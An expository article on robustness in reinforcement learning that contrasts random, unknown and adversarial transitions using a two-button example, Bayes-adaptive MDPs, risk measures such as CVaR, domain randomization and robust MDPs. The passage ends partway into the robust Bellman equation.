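# Random, Unknown and Adversarial Transitions as Separate Targets of Robustness in Reinforcement Learning

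## Three reasons why the next state can be uncertain

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns how to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. The results of its actions are rarely certain. When the agent controls a robot, for example, taking a step usually moves the robot forward, but occasionally the robot falls over. Loosely speaking, an agent is robust if it still does well when its actions turn out differently from how they did in training.

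The next state can be uncertain for at least three reasons. The world may be random, the agent's model of it may be incomplete or wrong, or somebody may be choosing what happens to make the agent fail. These situations call for different calculations, and a policy that is best in one can earn almost no reward in another. A toy problem with two buttons shows this.

### States, actions and returns

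The usual model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) define it in terms of states, actions, a transition kernel and rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a walking robot's position, posture and speed. An action is something the agent can do in that state. The transition kernel is a table of probabilities, whose entry P(s, a, s′) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Each step also brings a reward, which is a number.

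The "Markov" in the name stands for an assumption: the present state and action settle the probabilities of what comes next, so the route by which the robot got there makes no difference. (If the route does make a difference, the modeller has left something out of the state.)

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions. It may look only at the current state, or it may also use the date, or everything that has happened so far; in these last two cases the policy has memory. It may also randomise, for instance by going left with probability 0.7. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards counting for less:

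return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance, at each step, that the run ends and yields no further reward.

The return of a single run depends on chance, so the standard aim is to find a policy with the highest expected, or average, return. Grand-Clément gives the classical proof that when the agent knows the kernel, some optimal policy takes one fixed action in each state, without memory or randomisation. So if remembering the past or randomising helps, the reason must be something other than the ordinary randomness of a known kernel.

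### A gust, a floor and a push

A two-legged robot is crossing a windy yard, and years of weather records give the distribution of the gusts. The gust at each step is drawn independently from that distribution. The transition kernel is fixed and known, and only the outcome varies. Ten more years of records would not make the next gust any more predictable. These are random transitions, and researchers call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, after the Latin word for dice.

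Nobody has measured the coefficient of friction of the concrete under the robot's feet, but it is the same at step 500 as at step 1. The transition kernel is therefore fixed but unknown. Each slip is evidence about the kernel, and a robot that keeps track of its slips can shorten its stride accordingly. Researchers call this uncertainty epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, and more data can reduce it.

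The next state can also be uncertain because a person is trying to make the robot fall. The person watches it walk and picks the moment and direction of each push. The robot cannot rely on any distribution of pushes, because the person can change plans as soon as it adapts. These are adversarial transitions, and an MDP with such a second player is a stochastic game. The opponent's strength depends heavily on what they know when choosing a push. A person who must commit before seeing which way the robot steps is a much weaker opponent than one who can wait until its foot is in the air.

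Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, illustrate the first two cases with a car. If a driver presses the accelerator with the same force ten times, the car reaches ten slightly different speeds because of small effects that nobody can track. This uncertainty is aleatoric. Uncertainty about the car's mass, if it is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, is epistemic, because better scales would reduce it. They grant that what counts as irreducible may be a matter of philosophical debate. They also point out that the two kinds can occur together. The robot may face gusts whose distribution it doesn't know. More weather records would then improve its estimates of the probabilities but wouldn't remove the randomness of the next gust.

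*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the difference between a quantity that stays fixed and one that changes at every step. It starts from a probability distribution over transition kernels. A static kernel is drawn once from that distribution and kept for the whole run, while resampled kernels are drawn independently at every step.

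This difference changes the average return even for an agent that cannot learn and has nothing to decide. In one of their examples, a process earns 1 per step until it ends, and it survives each step with probability X, where X is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the average return is 2.56 if X is static (drawn once) and 1.82 if it is resampled at every step. When X is static, the average return for a given X is 1/(1 − γX), and high values of X raise the overall average because they produce very long runs. When X is resampled, only its mean matters, so the average return is 1/(1 − γ/2).

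Researchers often treat these cases as one. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), for instance, starts from a true kernel that is "unknown or subject to perturbations" and covers both possibilities with a single set of kernels around the training environment's kernel. This can be legitimate for a worst-case guarantee. But an agent can learn about an unknown kernel that stays fixed, while it may not be able to learn about one that somebody keeps perturbing, and a single set doesn't indicate which of the two the agent faces.

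Mykel Kochenderfer, who directs Stanford's Intelligent Systems Laboratory, makes nearly the same distinctions in *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022), a Stanford HAI interview about his textbook. He separates uncertainty about the effects of our actions from uncertainty about our model of the world and about how others will respond. He also lists uncertainty about the present state of the world, but a false sensor reading is a different problem from the ones here because it leaves the true state unchanged. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), the next transition starts from that true state, whatever reading the agent received.

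### Too little data, or the wrong simulator

The agent can be uncertain about the transition kernel in two ways, and more data of the same sort removes only one of them.

Suppose the robot's simulator has a single friction parameter, and the real yard is uniform concrete. Then some value of the parameter is correct, and the robot is uncertain because it hasn't walked far enough to find it. Statisticians call the search for this value calibration. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, describe it as adjusting a model's unknown parameters to fit physical observations of the particular system.

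Now suppose there is a patch of oil by the gate. No setting of the single dial is right both on the oil and off it. This is simulator error (statisticians call it misspecification), which *General Bayesian L^2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) defines as the case where no parameter values make the model equal to the physical system for all inputs. If the robot keeps collecting slips and fitting its one dial, its estimate will settle on a compromise between oil and concrete. The error bars will still shrink, because the calculation is based on the assumption that a correct setting exists, but they measure only how well the robot has located the best setting of a wrong model.

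Kennedy and O'Hagan addressed the gap between model and reality by treating it as another unknown, in this case a function, and estimating it along with the parameters. This helps where the gap has been observed, but a robot that has never walked near the gate has no observations of the gap there.

The vocabulary for this split is confusing. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) uses "approximation uncertainty" for uncertainty from too little data and "model uncertainty" for doubt about the model class, and it observes that most learning methods ignore model uncertainty by assuming that the model is valid. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) objects that "approximation error" already has a meaning in statistics. There it is the gap between the best model in the class and the best possible model, which is closer to what the 2019 paper calls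 model uncertainty. "Limited data" and "simulator error" are clumsier names but harder to mix up.

### What the agent should maximise

Each of the three cases has a natural objective:

- Random transitions: maximise E[return], the average over the luck of the draw under a known kernel.
- Unknown transitions: maximise the average of E[return] over a posterior (the probabilities that the agent gives to the possible kernels in the light of its data), with policies that may learn during the run.
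- Adversarial transitions: maximise the minimum of E[return] over a set of kernels, or over everything an opponent could do.

The standard formalization of the middle objective is the Bayes-adaptive MDP. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) explains that this model expands the state to include the agent's current beliefs about the transition kernel. When the agent learns something from a step, the state changes, so the expected return includes the value of learning.

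Each cause of uncertainty has a natural objective, but an engineer can choose a different one. For example, she can handle an unknown kernel by planning for the worst case. She defines an uncertainty set of plausible kernels and judges each policy by its lowest return over that set, which makes the problem a robust MDP. Badings and colleagues give a reason to prefer this approach when all she knows is that a mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg. An average requires likelihoods, and the range alone doesn't justify calling one mass more likely than another. They add that the Bayesian approach is also possible when the likelihoods are available. Rigter gives the usual objection to worst-case planning, which is that the resulting policy may do worse in the vast majority of cases in order to do better in a very unlikely one.

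He also points out that the worst-case objective minimises an expected return over kernels. A robust MDP therefore protects against uncertainty about the kernel but is risk-neutral about the randomness within each kernel. A policy that makes a robot fall in one run out of ten, under every kernel in the set, can be optimal if the other nine runs have high enough returns. That is reasonable for a robot that makes the trip thousands of times, but much less so for one that makes it once.

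### Two buttons

Grand-Clément's notes contain an example small enough to solve by hand under all of these assumptions. It has three states. In the starting state, s₀, the agent presses either a left or a right button. One button leads to a good state G and the other to a bad state B. From either state, the agent returns to s₀ whatever it does, earning 1 from G and 0 from B. This repeats forever.

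Write q for the chance of reaching G in a round, and suppose for the moment that it is the same in every round. Let v be the expected return from s₀. The press itself earns nothing. One step later the agent collects 1 with probability q, and a step after that it is back where it started, so

v = γq + γ²v, which gives v = γq/(1 − γ²).

At γ = 0.9 the fraction γ/(1 − γ²) is 0.9/0.19, or 4.74. Everything now depends on how large the agent can make q.

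If it knows which button is right, it presses that one every time. Then q = 1 and the return is 4.74.

Suppose instead that a fair coin flip decides how the buttons are wired before every round. Each button then leads to G with probability ½, whatever happened in earlier rounds, so every policy has q = ½ and a return of 2.37.

Next, let the wiring be fixed but unknown, with equal odds. The first press succeeds with probability ½, and its reward arrives with a discount of γ. But the agent sees where it ended up, and that one observation settles the matter: if it reached G it keeps to the same button, and if it reached B it switches. From the second round on it succeeds every time. The later rounds are worth γ³ + γ⁵ + …, so the return is

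γ(½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)) = 0.9 × (0.5 + 4.263) = 4.29.

Ignorance lowers the agent's return by 0.45, which is half of one discounted reward, and this loss occurs only once. An agent without memory can't limit the loss in this way. Its best return is 2.37, which it can get, for instance, by tossing a coin every round.

Here the best average over the two wirings, 4.29, is also the best possible worst case. An agent that picks its first button by a coin toss earns 4.29 under either wiring, and no policy can guarantee more than the best average. An agent that always tries left first has the same average but a lower guarantee, because it earns 4.74 if left is the correct button and 3.84 if it isn't.

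The two objectives agree because the odds are equal. If the agent has grounds to give the left button a 90 per cent chance, the best average rises to 4.65, which the agent gets by trying left first. The best guarantee stays at 4.29, and the Bayesian and worst-case planners then press differently.

In the adversarial case, an opponent controls the wiring and chooses which button leads to G in each round. She knows the agent's policy and everything that has happened so far, but not which button the agent is about to press. If the agent presses left with probability x, she can set its chance of success to x or 1 − x, and she picks the smaller. The agent's best choice is therefore x = ½, which keeps q at ½ in every round and gives a return of 2.37.

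The agent also earns 2.37 when a coin rewires the buttons, but in that case every policy earns that much, including "always press left". Against the opponent, "always press left" earns nothing, because she always wires left to B, so the agent has to be unpredictable to earn 2.37.

In the final case, the opponent sets the wiring after seeing which button the agent pressed, and nothing else changes. Whichever button it was, she chooses the wiring that sends the agent to B, so q = 0 and the return is 0 for every policy. In effect, both buttons lead to B, which neither original wiring allows. Her power to set the result of each action separately is a case of rectangularity.

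Here is what three simple policies earn in each situation. The last policy tosses a coin to choose its first button, then always presses whichever button that first press showed to be right.

| Policy | Fixed wiring, equal odds | Coin rewires each round | Opponent moves before the press | Opponent sees the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 2.37 | 2.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin every round | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 0 |
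| Learn from the first press | 4.29 | 2.37 | 0.45 | 0 |

The learner is the best possible policy in the first column, but it loses nearly everything in the third because the opponent can predict every press after the first round. Its 0.45 there is the expected return from the first press, which is random. The coin-tosser has the best available guarantee against the opponent, but if the wiring is fixed, it earns only slightly more than half of what it could have.

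With a small change, the same example illustrates simulator error. Suppose the correct button alternates between left and right each round, but the learner still assumes the wiring is permanent. Its first press succeeds half the time. After that it sticks to one button, which fails in the second round, works in the third, fails in the fourth, and so on. Its return is 2.17, less than it would have got by choosing buttons with a coin toss, even though there is no opponent. Neither permanent wiring could produce the results of the first two rounds, so the learner could have detected the error by then if it had checked its model against its data, but it doesn't do so.

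In this example, memory helps only when the wiring is fixed but unknown, because past transitions then carry information about the next step that the current state doesn't. Fresh coin tosses leave no such information. An opponent who is free to choose again can make whatever the agent has learned out of date, and Grand-Clément accordingly finds no value in learning against her. A 2005 paper by Iyengar on robust MDPs, quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), makes the related point that memoryless policies are not optimal against an adversary who must stick to one kernel.

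This rule needs two qualifications. Grand-Clément constructs another small game in which the opponent has to choose the kernel before she learns the current state. At the start she doesn't know where the agent is, but afterwards she can work it out. The best policy randomises differently at the first step than at later ones and guarantees 5/16, while the best policy that ignores the time step guarantees 3/10. So the agent gains from knowing the time step, although it still learns nothing about its opponent. The argument against learning also assumes that the opponent responds to the agent. If the person in the yard always pushes the robot from the left out of habit, the pushes are more like the friction of the concrete, and the robot should learn to lean against them.

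## Theory of random and unknown transitions: averages, beliefs and learning

The two-button game takes one line of algebra because the agent is back at the start after every second step. Most problems don't loop so neatly, and the general tool for them is the Bellman equation. Write V(s) for the highest expected return that the agent can get from state s. If it knows the kernel, then

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

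where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For each action, the sum averages the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. This works because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so one can split the return into the next reward and everything after it. By the Markov assumption, the part that comes after depends only on s′.

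V appears on both sides, but a computer can approximate it by starting with V = 0 everywhere, computing the right-hand side, substituting the result for V and repeating. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes at most 44 passes at γ = 0.9 and up to 459 at γ = 0.99. Grand-Clément notes that most algorithms for MDPs also slow down roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

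### When the average is the right target

Suppose that the robot earns 10 if it crosses the yard and −100 if it falls, and that it falls in 5% of crossings. The expected return is 4.5. If the robot crosses 10,000 times and falls are independent, its average return per crossing will almost certainly be within half a point of 4.5, so an owner who cares about the total can maximise the expectation and ignore everything else about the distribution. If the robot crosses only once, the return is either 10 or −100, and the owner may reasonably prefer a slower route that always earns 4.

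Repetition also doesn't justify using the average when one bad result prevents later repetitions. Suppose a gambler stakes all her money every round on a bet that doubles it with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it. Her expected wealth grows by 20% a round, so after 20 rounds it is 38 times her original stake, but she has only about one chance in 27,000 of having any money left. Her expected wealth is high because in that rare case she has about a million times her original stake.

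One remedy is to keep the model and change what the agent maximises. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, define it through the value at risk VaR_α, which is the smallest number z such that the return is z or less with probability at least α:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u du.

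For a single crossing of the yard, the worst 5% of outcomes are all falls, so CVaR at α = 0.05 is −100. The worst 10% are half falls and half safe arrivals, which gives −45, and at α = 1 we are back to the ordinary average of 4.5. (Some authors index CVaR by the fraction that they leave out. In Benyamine and colleagues, the average over the worst 5% is the CVaR at level 0.95.)

The entropic risk measure instead uses every outcome but gives bad ones exponentially more weight:

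ERM_β = (1/β) ln E[exp(β × return)], with β < 0 for a cautious agent.

As β approaches zero this becomes the expected return, and as β goes to minus infinity it becomes the worst possible return. The crossing has a value of 0.45 at β = −0.01 and −70 at β = −0.1. The effect of β depends on the units of reward, so an engineer who switches from euros to cents without rescaling β will get a much more cautious robot, whereas CVaR ranks policies the same way in either unit.

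The simple Bellman equation fails for both measures. The next loss matters to CVaR only if it would put the whole run among the worst fraction α of runs, which depends on how much the agent has already earned. Rigter and colleagues point out that the best policy for CVaR may therefore need memory, even with a known kernel. The classical result that a known kernel makes memory useless is about expected returns. Benyamine and colleagues explain that enlarging the state restores a Bellman equation, and that it is enough to add a running total of rewards for CVaR and the time step for entropic risk. Applying the risk measure separately at every step instead gives a Bellman equation on the original states, but the result is harder to interpret because it can change with the order in which the same rewards arrive.

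### A fixed unknown ties the steps together

Now let the kernel be fixed but unknown. After collecting data D, the agent has a posterior p(P | D) over kernels, and the natural objective is

maximise over policies π: ∫ E[return | π, P] p(P | D) dP.

The inner expectation averages over random outcomes under one kernel, and the integral averages over kernels. Replacing the unknown kernel with its average merges the two averages. This doesn't change the answer for a single step, but over many steps it can make the answer badly wrong.

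Suppose a robot has to take 100 steps, and any failure ends the run. In one version, each step fails with a known probability of 1%. In another, the failure probability is either 0% or 2% for the whole run, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. The first step is equally dangerous in both versions, since half of 2% is 1%. But the robot survives all 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366 in the first version and ½ + ½ × 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.566 in the second. If an opponent can set the failure probability anywhere up to 2%, the opponent always chooses 2%, and the survival probability drops to 0.133.

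The difference is larger with ten identical robots. When the chance is unknown, it is the same for all ten, perhaps because they have the same faulty joint. In the other version, each robot's outcome is independent of the others'.

| Failure chance per step | One robot survives | All ten fail | All ten survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known 1% | 0.366 | 1% | 1 in 23,000 |
| Fixed 0% or 2%, equal odds | 0.566 | 12% | 50% |
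| Opponent always picks 2% | 0.133 | 24% | practically never |

An operator who replaces the unknown chance with its 1% average will be too pessimistic about each robot and still underestimate the risk of losing the whole fleet by a factor of more than ten. Spare robots protect against independent failures, but much less against a defect they all share.

The steps are correlated because each one is evidence about the others. After a robot has survived 100 steps, the probability that it has the harmless kernel has risen from 50% to about 88%, and its chance of failing on the next step has fallen from 1% to 0.23%. Under the known 1% kernel, that chance is still 1%.

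A fixed unknown probability gives the higher survival rate in the middle row, but in other problems it can do worse than a known one. Suppose the robot is stuck in a ditch and the same percentages are its chance of getting out on each attempt. With a known 1% chance, it gets out within 100 attempts with probability 0.634. With a fixed chance that is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, this drops to 0.434, because there is a 50% chance that no attempt can work. If the robot has a second way of getting out, it should at some point give up on the first, and it has to count its failures to know when.

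### Putting beliefs into the state

The Bayes-adaptive MDP makes this counting part of the model. A convenient way to describe the agent's beliefs is to give each state and action a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. It has one positive number n(s, a, s′) for each possible next state, and these numbers behave like counts of past observations. Let N(s, a) be their sum. The agent's probability that action a leads from s to s′ is then

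n(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).

When the agent takes action a in state s and lands in s′, it adds 1 to n(s, a, s′) and leaves every other count unchanged. For Dirichlet beliefs, this update is exactly Bayes' rule. For example, a robot that starts with one imaginary slip and one imaginary safe step estimates the chance of slipping as ½. After two slips in ten real steps, its counts are 3 slips in 12 steps, so its estimate is ¼.

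The next move is to treat the whole table of counts n as part of the state. The enlarged state is the pair (s, n), and its kernel is fully known: the agent can compute the probability of each next state from its counts, and it knows how the counts will change in each case. The ordinary Bellman equation therefore applies again:

V(s, n) = maxₐ Σ [n(s, a, s′)/N(s, a)] × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, n⁺)],

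where n⁺ is the table after adding 1 to n(s, a, s′).

A policy for this enlarged problem picks its action from s and n alone. In the original problem, the same policy depends on history, because n summarises everything that has happened so far. The robot may need a different stride on the same patch of concrete if it has slipped five times since its last visit. The sum already includes the value of learning, through V(s′, n⁺), so the designer doesn't need to add a curiosity bonus.

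The agent learns faster when its starting counts are smaller. In a betting game that Rigter and colleagues use as a test, the counts start at 10/11 for a win and 1/11 for a loss, so the chance of winning the first bet is 91%. Because these counts add up to only one observation, a single loss lowers the agent's estimate of its chance of winning the next bet to 45%.

Benyamine and colleagues' survival process shows why the state has to include the belief even when there are no decisions to make. The process earns 1 per step and continues with a probability X, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. At γ = ½, its value is 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386 if X is static. If X is resampled at each step, the value solves v = 1 + ½ × ½ × v, which gives 4/3. Putting 1.386 into the right-hand side gives 1.347 rather than 1.386, so Benyamine and colleagues conclude that the Bellman equation on states fails for the static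 average.

It fails because surviving one step makes high values of X more likely, which raises the mean of X from ½ to ⅔. Under this updated belief, the process is worth 1.545, and 1 + ½ × ½ × 1.545 = 1.386. The Bellman equation therefore holds again when the state includes the belief.

### Generalisation as a hidden state

Engineers often train an agent on a limited number of situations and then deploy it in new ones without planning for it to learn further. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that such an agent faces the same kind of problem even when it observes the full state.

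They describe the problem as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state. In their "epistemic POMDP", every episode begins by drawing one complete MDP, M, from the posterior given the training data, and M stays fixed until the episode ends. The true state is the pair (M, s), but the agent sees only s. They prove that if the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time, so the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is also the best one to deploy.

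*Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the epistemic POMDP as an instance of the Bayes-adaptive MDP and plans from fixed datasets on this basis. The difference is mostly in how success is measured. Much work on Bayesian reinforcement learning measures performance over a long period of online learning, whereas Ghosh and colleagues measure it over one test episode. The agent then has less time to use what it learns by exploring, so thorough exploration may not be worthwhile.

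In their simplest experiment, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into repeated guessing. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and names its category. A correct guess ends the episode, while a wrong guess gives a reward of −1 and the agent guesses again about the same picture. The picture determines the answer, so this is an ordinary MDP, and its optimal policy always gives the same answer to the same picture. They trained DQN, a standard algorithm, on this task. On new pictures, the trained policy was either right immediately or repeated the same wrong answer at every step. Its test performance improved when it was changed to guess at random after a first mistake, or to try the labels in order of confidence.

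All three versions did equally well on the training pictures. Their training returns therefore couldn't show which policy would work well with incomplete knowledge, and gave no reason to prefer the version with memory.

Ghosh and colleagues also imagine a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a hand-drawn map or peek through the windows of each enclosure, and peeking succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo. Standard training teaches the robot to use the map, because it can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly. In a new zoo, peeking is better if the robot misreads more than 5% of unfamiliar maps. Training on more zoos could eventually make the map the better choice, but until then the best policy depends on how unsure the robot should be about its map-reading.

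### Redrawing the kernel at every step

Suppose the transition kernel Pₜ is drawn independently from the same distribution at each step t, and the agent sees the states and its own actions but never the kernels. Then the agent has nothing to learn. In fact, every policy, with or without memory, has the same distribution of returns as it would under the mean kernel P̄ = E[Pₜ].

To prove this, take any sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, …, s_T. For given kernels, its probability is the chance of starting in s₀ multiplied by

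π(aₜ | history up to sₜ) × Pₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

for each step t from 0 to T − 1. Now average over the kernels. The agent can't see them, so the factors π(aₜ | …) are the same whatever the kernels are. What is left is the average of a product of independent terms, and this equals the product of their averages, P̄(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). So the sequence has the same probability as under P̄. This holds for every finite sequence, and therefore the returns have the same distribution too.

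The proof requires the kernels at different steps to be independent, and a static kernel fails this condition because every step uses the same draw. In the survival process, the chance of surviving two steps under a static kernel is the average of X², which is ⅓, whereas independent draws would give the square of the average, which is ¼. The proof also requires the kernels to stay hidden from the agent. A robot that can read the friction off a gauge before each stride can adapt to it and do better than it would under P̄.

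The whole distribution of returns is the same, so its CVaR and entropic risk are too. The equivalence doesn't extend to a worst case over the kernels, because replacing the possible kernels with their mean removes the bad ones that a worst-case planner guards against.

The result matters for domain randomization, where an agent trains in a simulator whose physical parameters vary at random. If the simulator draws a new friction coefficient at the start of each episode, the agent faces a static unknown. A policy with memory can learn to estimate the friction from its first few slips, while a policy without memory will learn the stride that works best on average across floors. If the simulator draws a new coefficient at every step, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with the mean kernel, where the varying friction just adds noise to the transitions. The agent then has no fixed friction to estimate,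 so training does not reward the ability to estimate it.

Redrawing at every step also makes long runs look too predictable. Suppose that friction changes the length of each stride by about 20% (one standard deviation) and that these errors add up. After 100 strides, the distance is typically off by 20% if one coefficient lasts the whole episode, but only by 2% if every stride has its own, because most of the errors cancel out. A robot trained with a new coefficient for every stride has almost never crossed a floor that was slippery throughout. Two training runs can therefore use the same range of frictions, and both count as domain randomization, but prepare the robot for different problems.

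Even episode-by-episode randomization matches the Bayesian objective only if the simulator's distribution of floors matches the engineer's posterior. Ghosh and colleagues make the related point that domain randomization introduces partial observability that need not be equivalent to that in the epistemic POMDP.

The two versions also differ in how hard they are to solve. With resampling, a planner can average the kernels into one table and solve the ordinary Bellman equation. With static kernels, finding the policy with the best average is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Benyamine and colleagues cite a 2007 proof by Le Tallec that this holds even for two equally weighted candidate kernels. Adding beliefs to the state doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run, and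 practical Bayesian planners therefore use approximations.

Benyamine and colleagues also ask which objectives over uncertain kernels satisfy a Bellman equation on the original states. They consider measures that depend only on the distribution of the expected return across kernels and that never fall when every return rises. For static kernels, only the worst case and the best case satisfy such an equation in general. For resampled kernels, the average does too. This may help explain why researchers so often plan for the worst case when the kernel is unknown. The worst case is easy to compute under the right assumptions, but that doesn't make it the right objective when the kernel isn't adversarial.

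### Caution about the kernel, or about everything

An average over kernels can hide a small chance that the policy is terrible. In 2010, Delage and Mannor proposed a percentile objective, which is to choose the policy with the highest y such that its expected return is at least y with probability at least 1 − ε over the possible kernels. With ε = 0.05, the engineer can be 95% sure that the policy's long-run average is at least y. According to Benyamine and colleagues, this problem is also NP-hard for general distributions over kernels.

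A percentile guarantee can jump as the confidence level changes, and it does not reflect how bad the outcomes beyond the percentile are. In the survival example, the chance of completing 100 steps is 1 under the harmless kernel and 0.133 under the bad one. The guarantee is therefore 0.133 at 90% confidence and 1 at 50%. The guarantee at 50% would still be 1 if the bad kernel killed every robot on its first step. CVaR over the kernels is more sensitive to such cases because it averages the expected returns under the worst kernels. Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019) use CVaR in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, with a planner that also keeps learning during the run.

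Like the worst-case objective, both of these are cautious only about which kernel is correct and are risk-neutral about the randomness of transitions under that kernel. Sharma and colleagues defend this by assuming that, once we know which model is correct, we understand its randomness well. Even if this holds, a well-understood risk can still be unacceptable.

Rigter and colleagues instead apply CVaR to the total return in the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which covers both the risk that the true kernel is a bad one and the risk of unlucky transitions under it. They give the example of an automated taxi driving through the city centre, where a trip may become disastrously long only if traffic is unexpectedly heavy and the taxi also hits a run of red lights. A planner that guards against only one of these can underestimate the risk of such a trip.

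In their betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and has six chances to bet up to 10. The chance of winning is fixed but unknown, with the prior of 10/11 wins and 1/11 losses described above. They tested each planner in 2,000 episodes, drawing a new chance of winning from the prior for each one. Four of the planners ended with the following amounts:

| Planner | Average of worst 3% | Average of worst 20% | Overall average |
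|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, maximises the average | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 |
| Bayesian, maximises CVaR at α = 0.2 | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| Bayesian, maximises CVaR at α = 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Mean kernel, maximises CVaR at α = 0.03 | 0.00 | 10.45 | 15.72 |

The most cautious Bayesian planner hardly bets, giving up about five-sixths of the average winnings to protect its original 10 units. Whether that is sensible can't be decided by mathematics alone, because it depends on the consequences of losing the money.

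The planner in the last row has the same objective as the one above it, but it replaces the unknown chance of winning with its mean of 10/11. It loses everything in the outcomes it was supposed to guard against. Rigter and colleagues explain that using the mean makes repeated losses look too unlikely. One can calculate the size of this error from their prior. With a known 10/11 chance of winning, someone who bets in every round loses all six bets about once in 1.8 million games. If the chance is fixed but unknown, this happens in 1.9% of games, because a first loss is evidence that the odds were bad all along.

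They found a similar pattern in a navigation task with four types of road whose travel times the agent doesn't know in advance. At α = 0.2, their planner averaged 27.76 over its worst fifth of episodes, compared with 20.42 for the mean-kernel planner and 21.46 for the Bayesian planner that maximised the average. Its overall average was lower, at 38.33 against 50.16 for the average-maximising planner. At α = 0.03, its lead over the mean-kernel planner was smaller (23.51 against 20.65), and a policy-gradient method did slightly better than both, with 23.92.

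These results are good evidence that it matters whether the planner treats the unknown kernel as fixed. They are weaker evidence of how the planners would perform in the real world, because every test episode drew its kernel from the same prior that the Bayesian planners used.

### Where the prior comes from

The usual objection to all of these methods is that their answers depend on a prior that somebody has to choose. Suppose one engineer gives the harmless kernel in the survival example a 90% chance and another gives it 10%. They will put the robot's chance of completing 100 steps at 0.913 and 0.219 respectively, and without more data the theory gives no way to tell who is right. Sharma and colleagues accept the objection. They expect priors to be inaccurate because experts often choose them by rule of thumb, and they add that any belief spread over several models is wrong in a sense,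 since only one model is true.

A common reply is that data eventually correct the prior. In *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, Lin and Zhou (2023) use a planner that updates its posterior and applies a risk measure at every step. They state that as the dataset grows, the posterior concentrates on the true parameter and the planner's optimal value converges to that of the true MDP. This result assumes that the true parameter belongs to the family under consideration, so it does not address simulator error.

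Learning can also take a long time when failures are rare. If the kernel is harmless, an engineer who initially gave that even odds needs 146 safe steps to become 95% sure of it, while one who gave it a 10% chance needs 255. Neither can become that sure within a single run of 100 steps. The difference between their priors soon stops mattering for a fleet that shares its data, but a robot that has to get its first crossing right must rely mostly on its prior.

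Another reply, from Sharma and colleagues, is to plan for a prior that is somewhat wrong. Applying CVaR to the models is equivalent to letting an adversary increase the probability of any model by a factor of up to 1/α before the run starts. They tested this on a simulated patient whose health runs from 0 (death) to 19 and starts at 3. The planner chooses among three treatments without knowing which of 15 response profiles the patient has. Its prior gives one profile a weight of 0.25 and each of the others about 0.054.

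With α = 1, the ordinary average, the planner did best when the prior was accurate, but its performance could fall quickly as the true mix of patients moved away from the prior. With α = 0.2, it was less sensitive to the mix but did worse under the original prior. With α = 0.6, it did almost as well as the average under the original prior and was more robust to changes in the mix. Sharma and colleagues also tried transforming the rewards exponentially, a common shortcut for adding caution, but this did worse across all the mixes they tried. They point out that this shortcut can't treat uncertainty about the model separately from ordinary randomness.

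The value of α limits this protection. At α = 0.2, the adversary can multiply a probability by at most five, so it can raise one of the less likely profiles from 0.054 to about 0.27. A real patient has one profile with certainty. The planner is therefore hedging against a clinic whose mix of patients differs from the prior, and it may still do badly for a particular patient with an unusual profile. If a patient responds in a way that isn't on the list of 15, that response has a prior probability of zero, which stays at zero when multiplied by five or updated by Bayes' rule, however many treatments fail.

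## Theory of worst cases: fixed models and moving opponents

A worst-case planner doesn't need a prior, only an uncertainty set. With 𝒰 for the set and π for the policy, the robust MDP problem is

max over π of min over P in 𝒰 of E[return | π, P].

Researchers imagine that a second player, called nature, picks P, even when the uncertainty comes from a badly measured floor and the robot has no opponent. In the formula, nature picks one kernel for the whole run. But the usual algorithms also give the right answer when nature picks again at every step, which is how people come to confuse an unknown floor with a hostile person.

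### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose first that nature can pick the probabilities for each state and action separately. Write 𝒰(s, a) for the possible lists of next-state probabilities after action a in state s. The robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = maxₐ min_p Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

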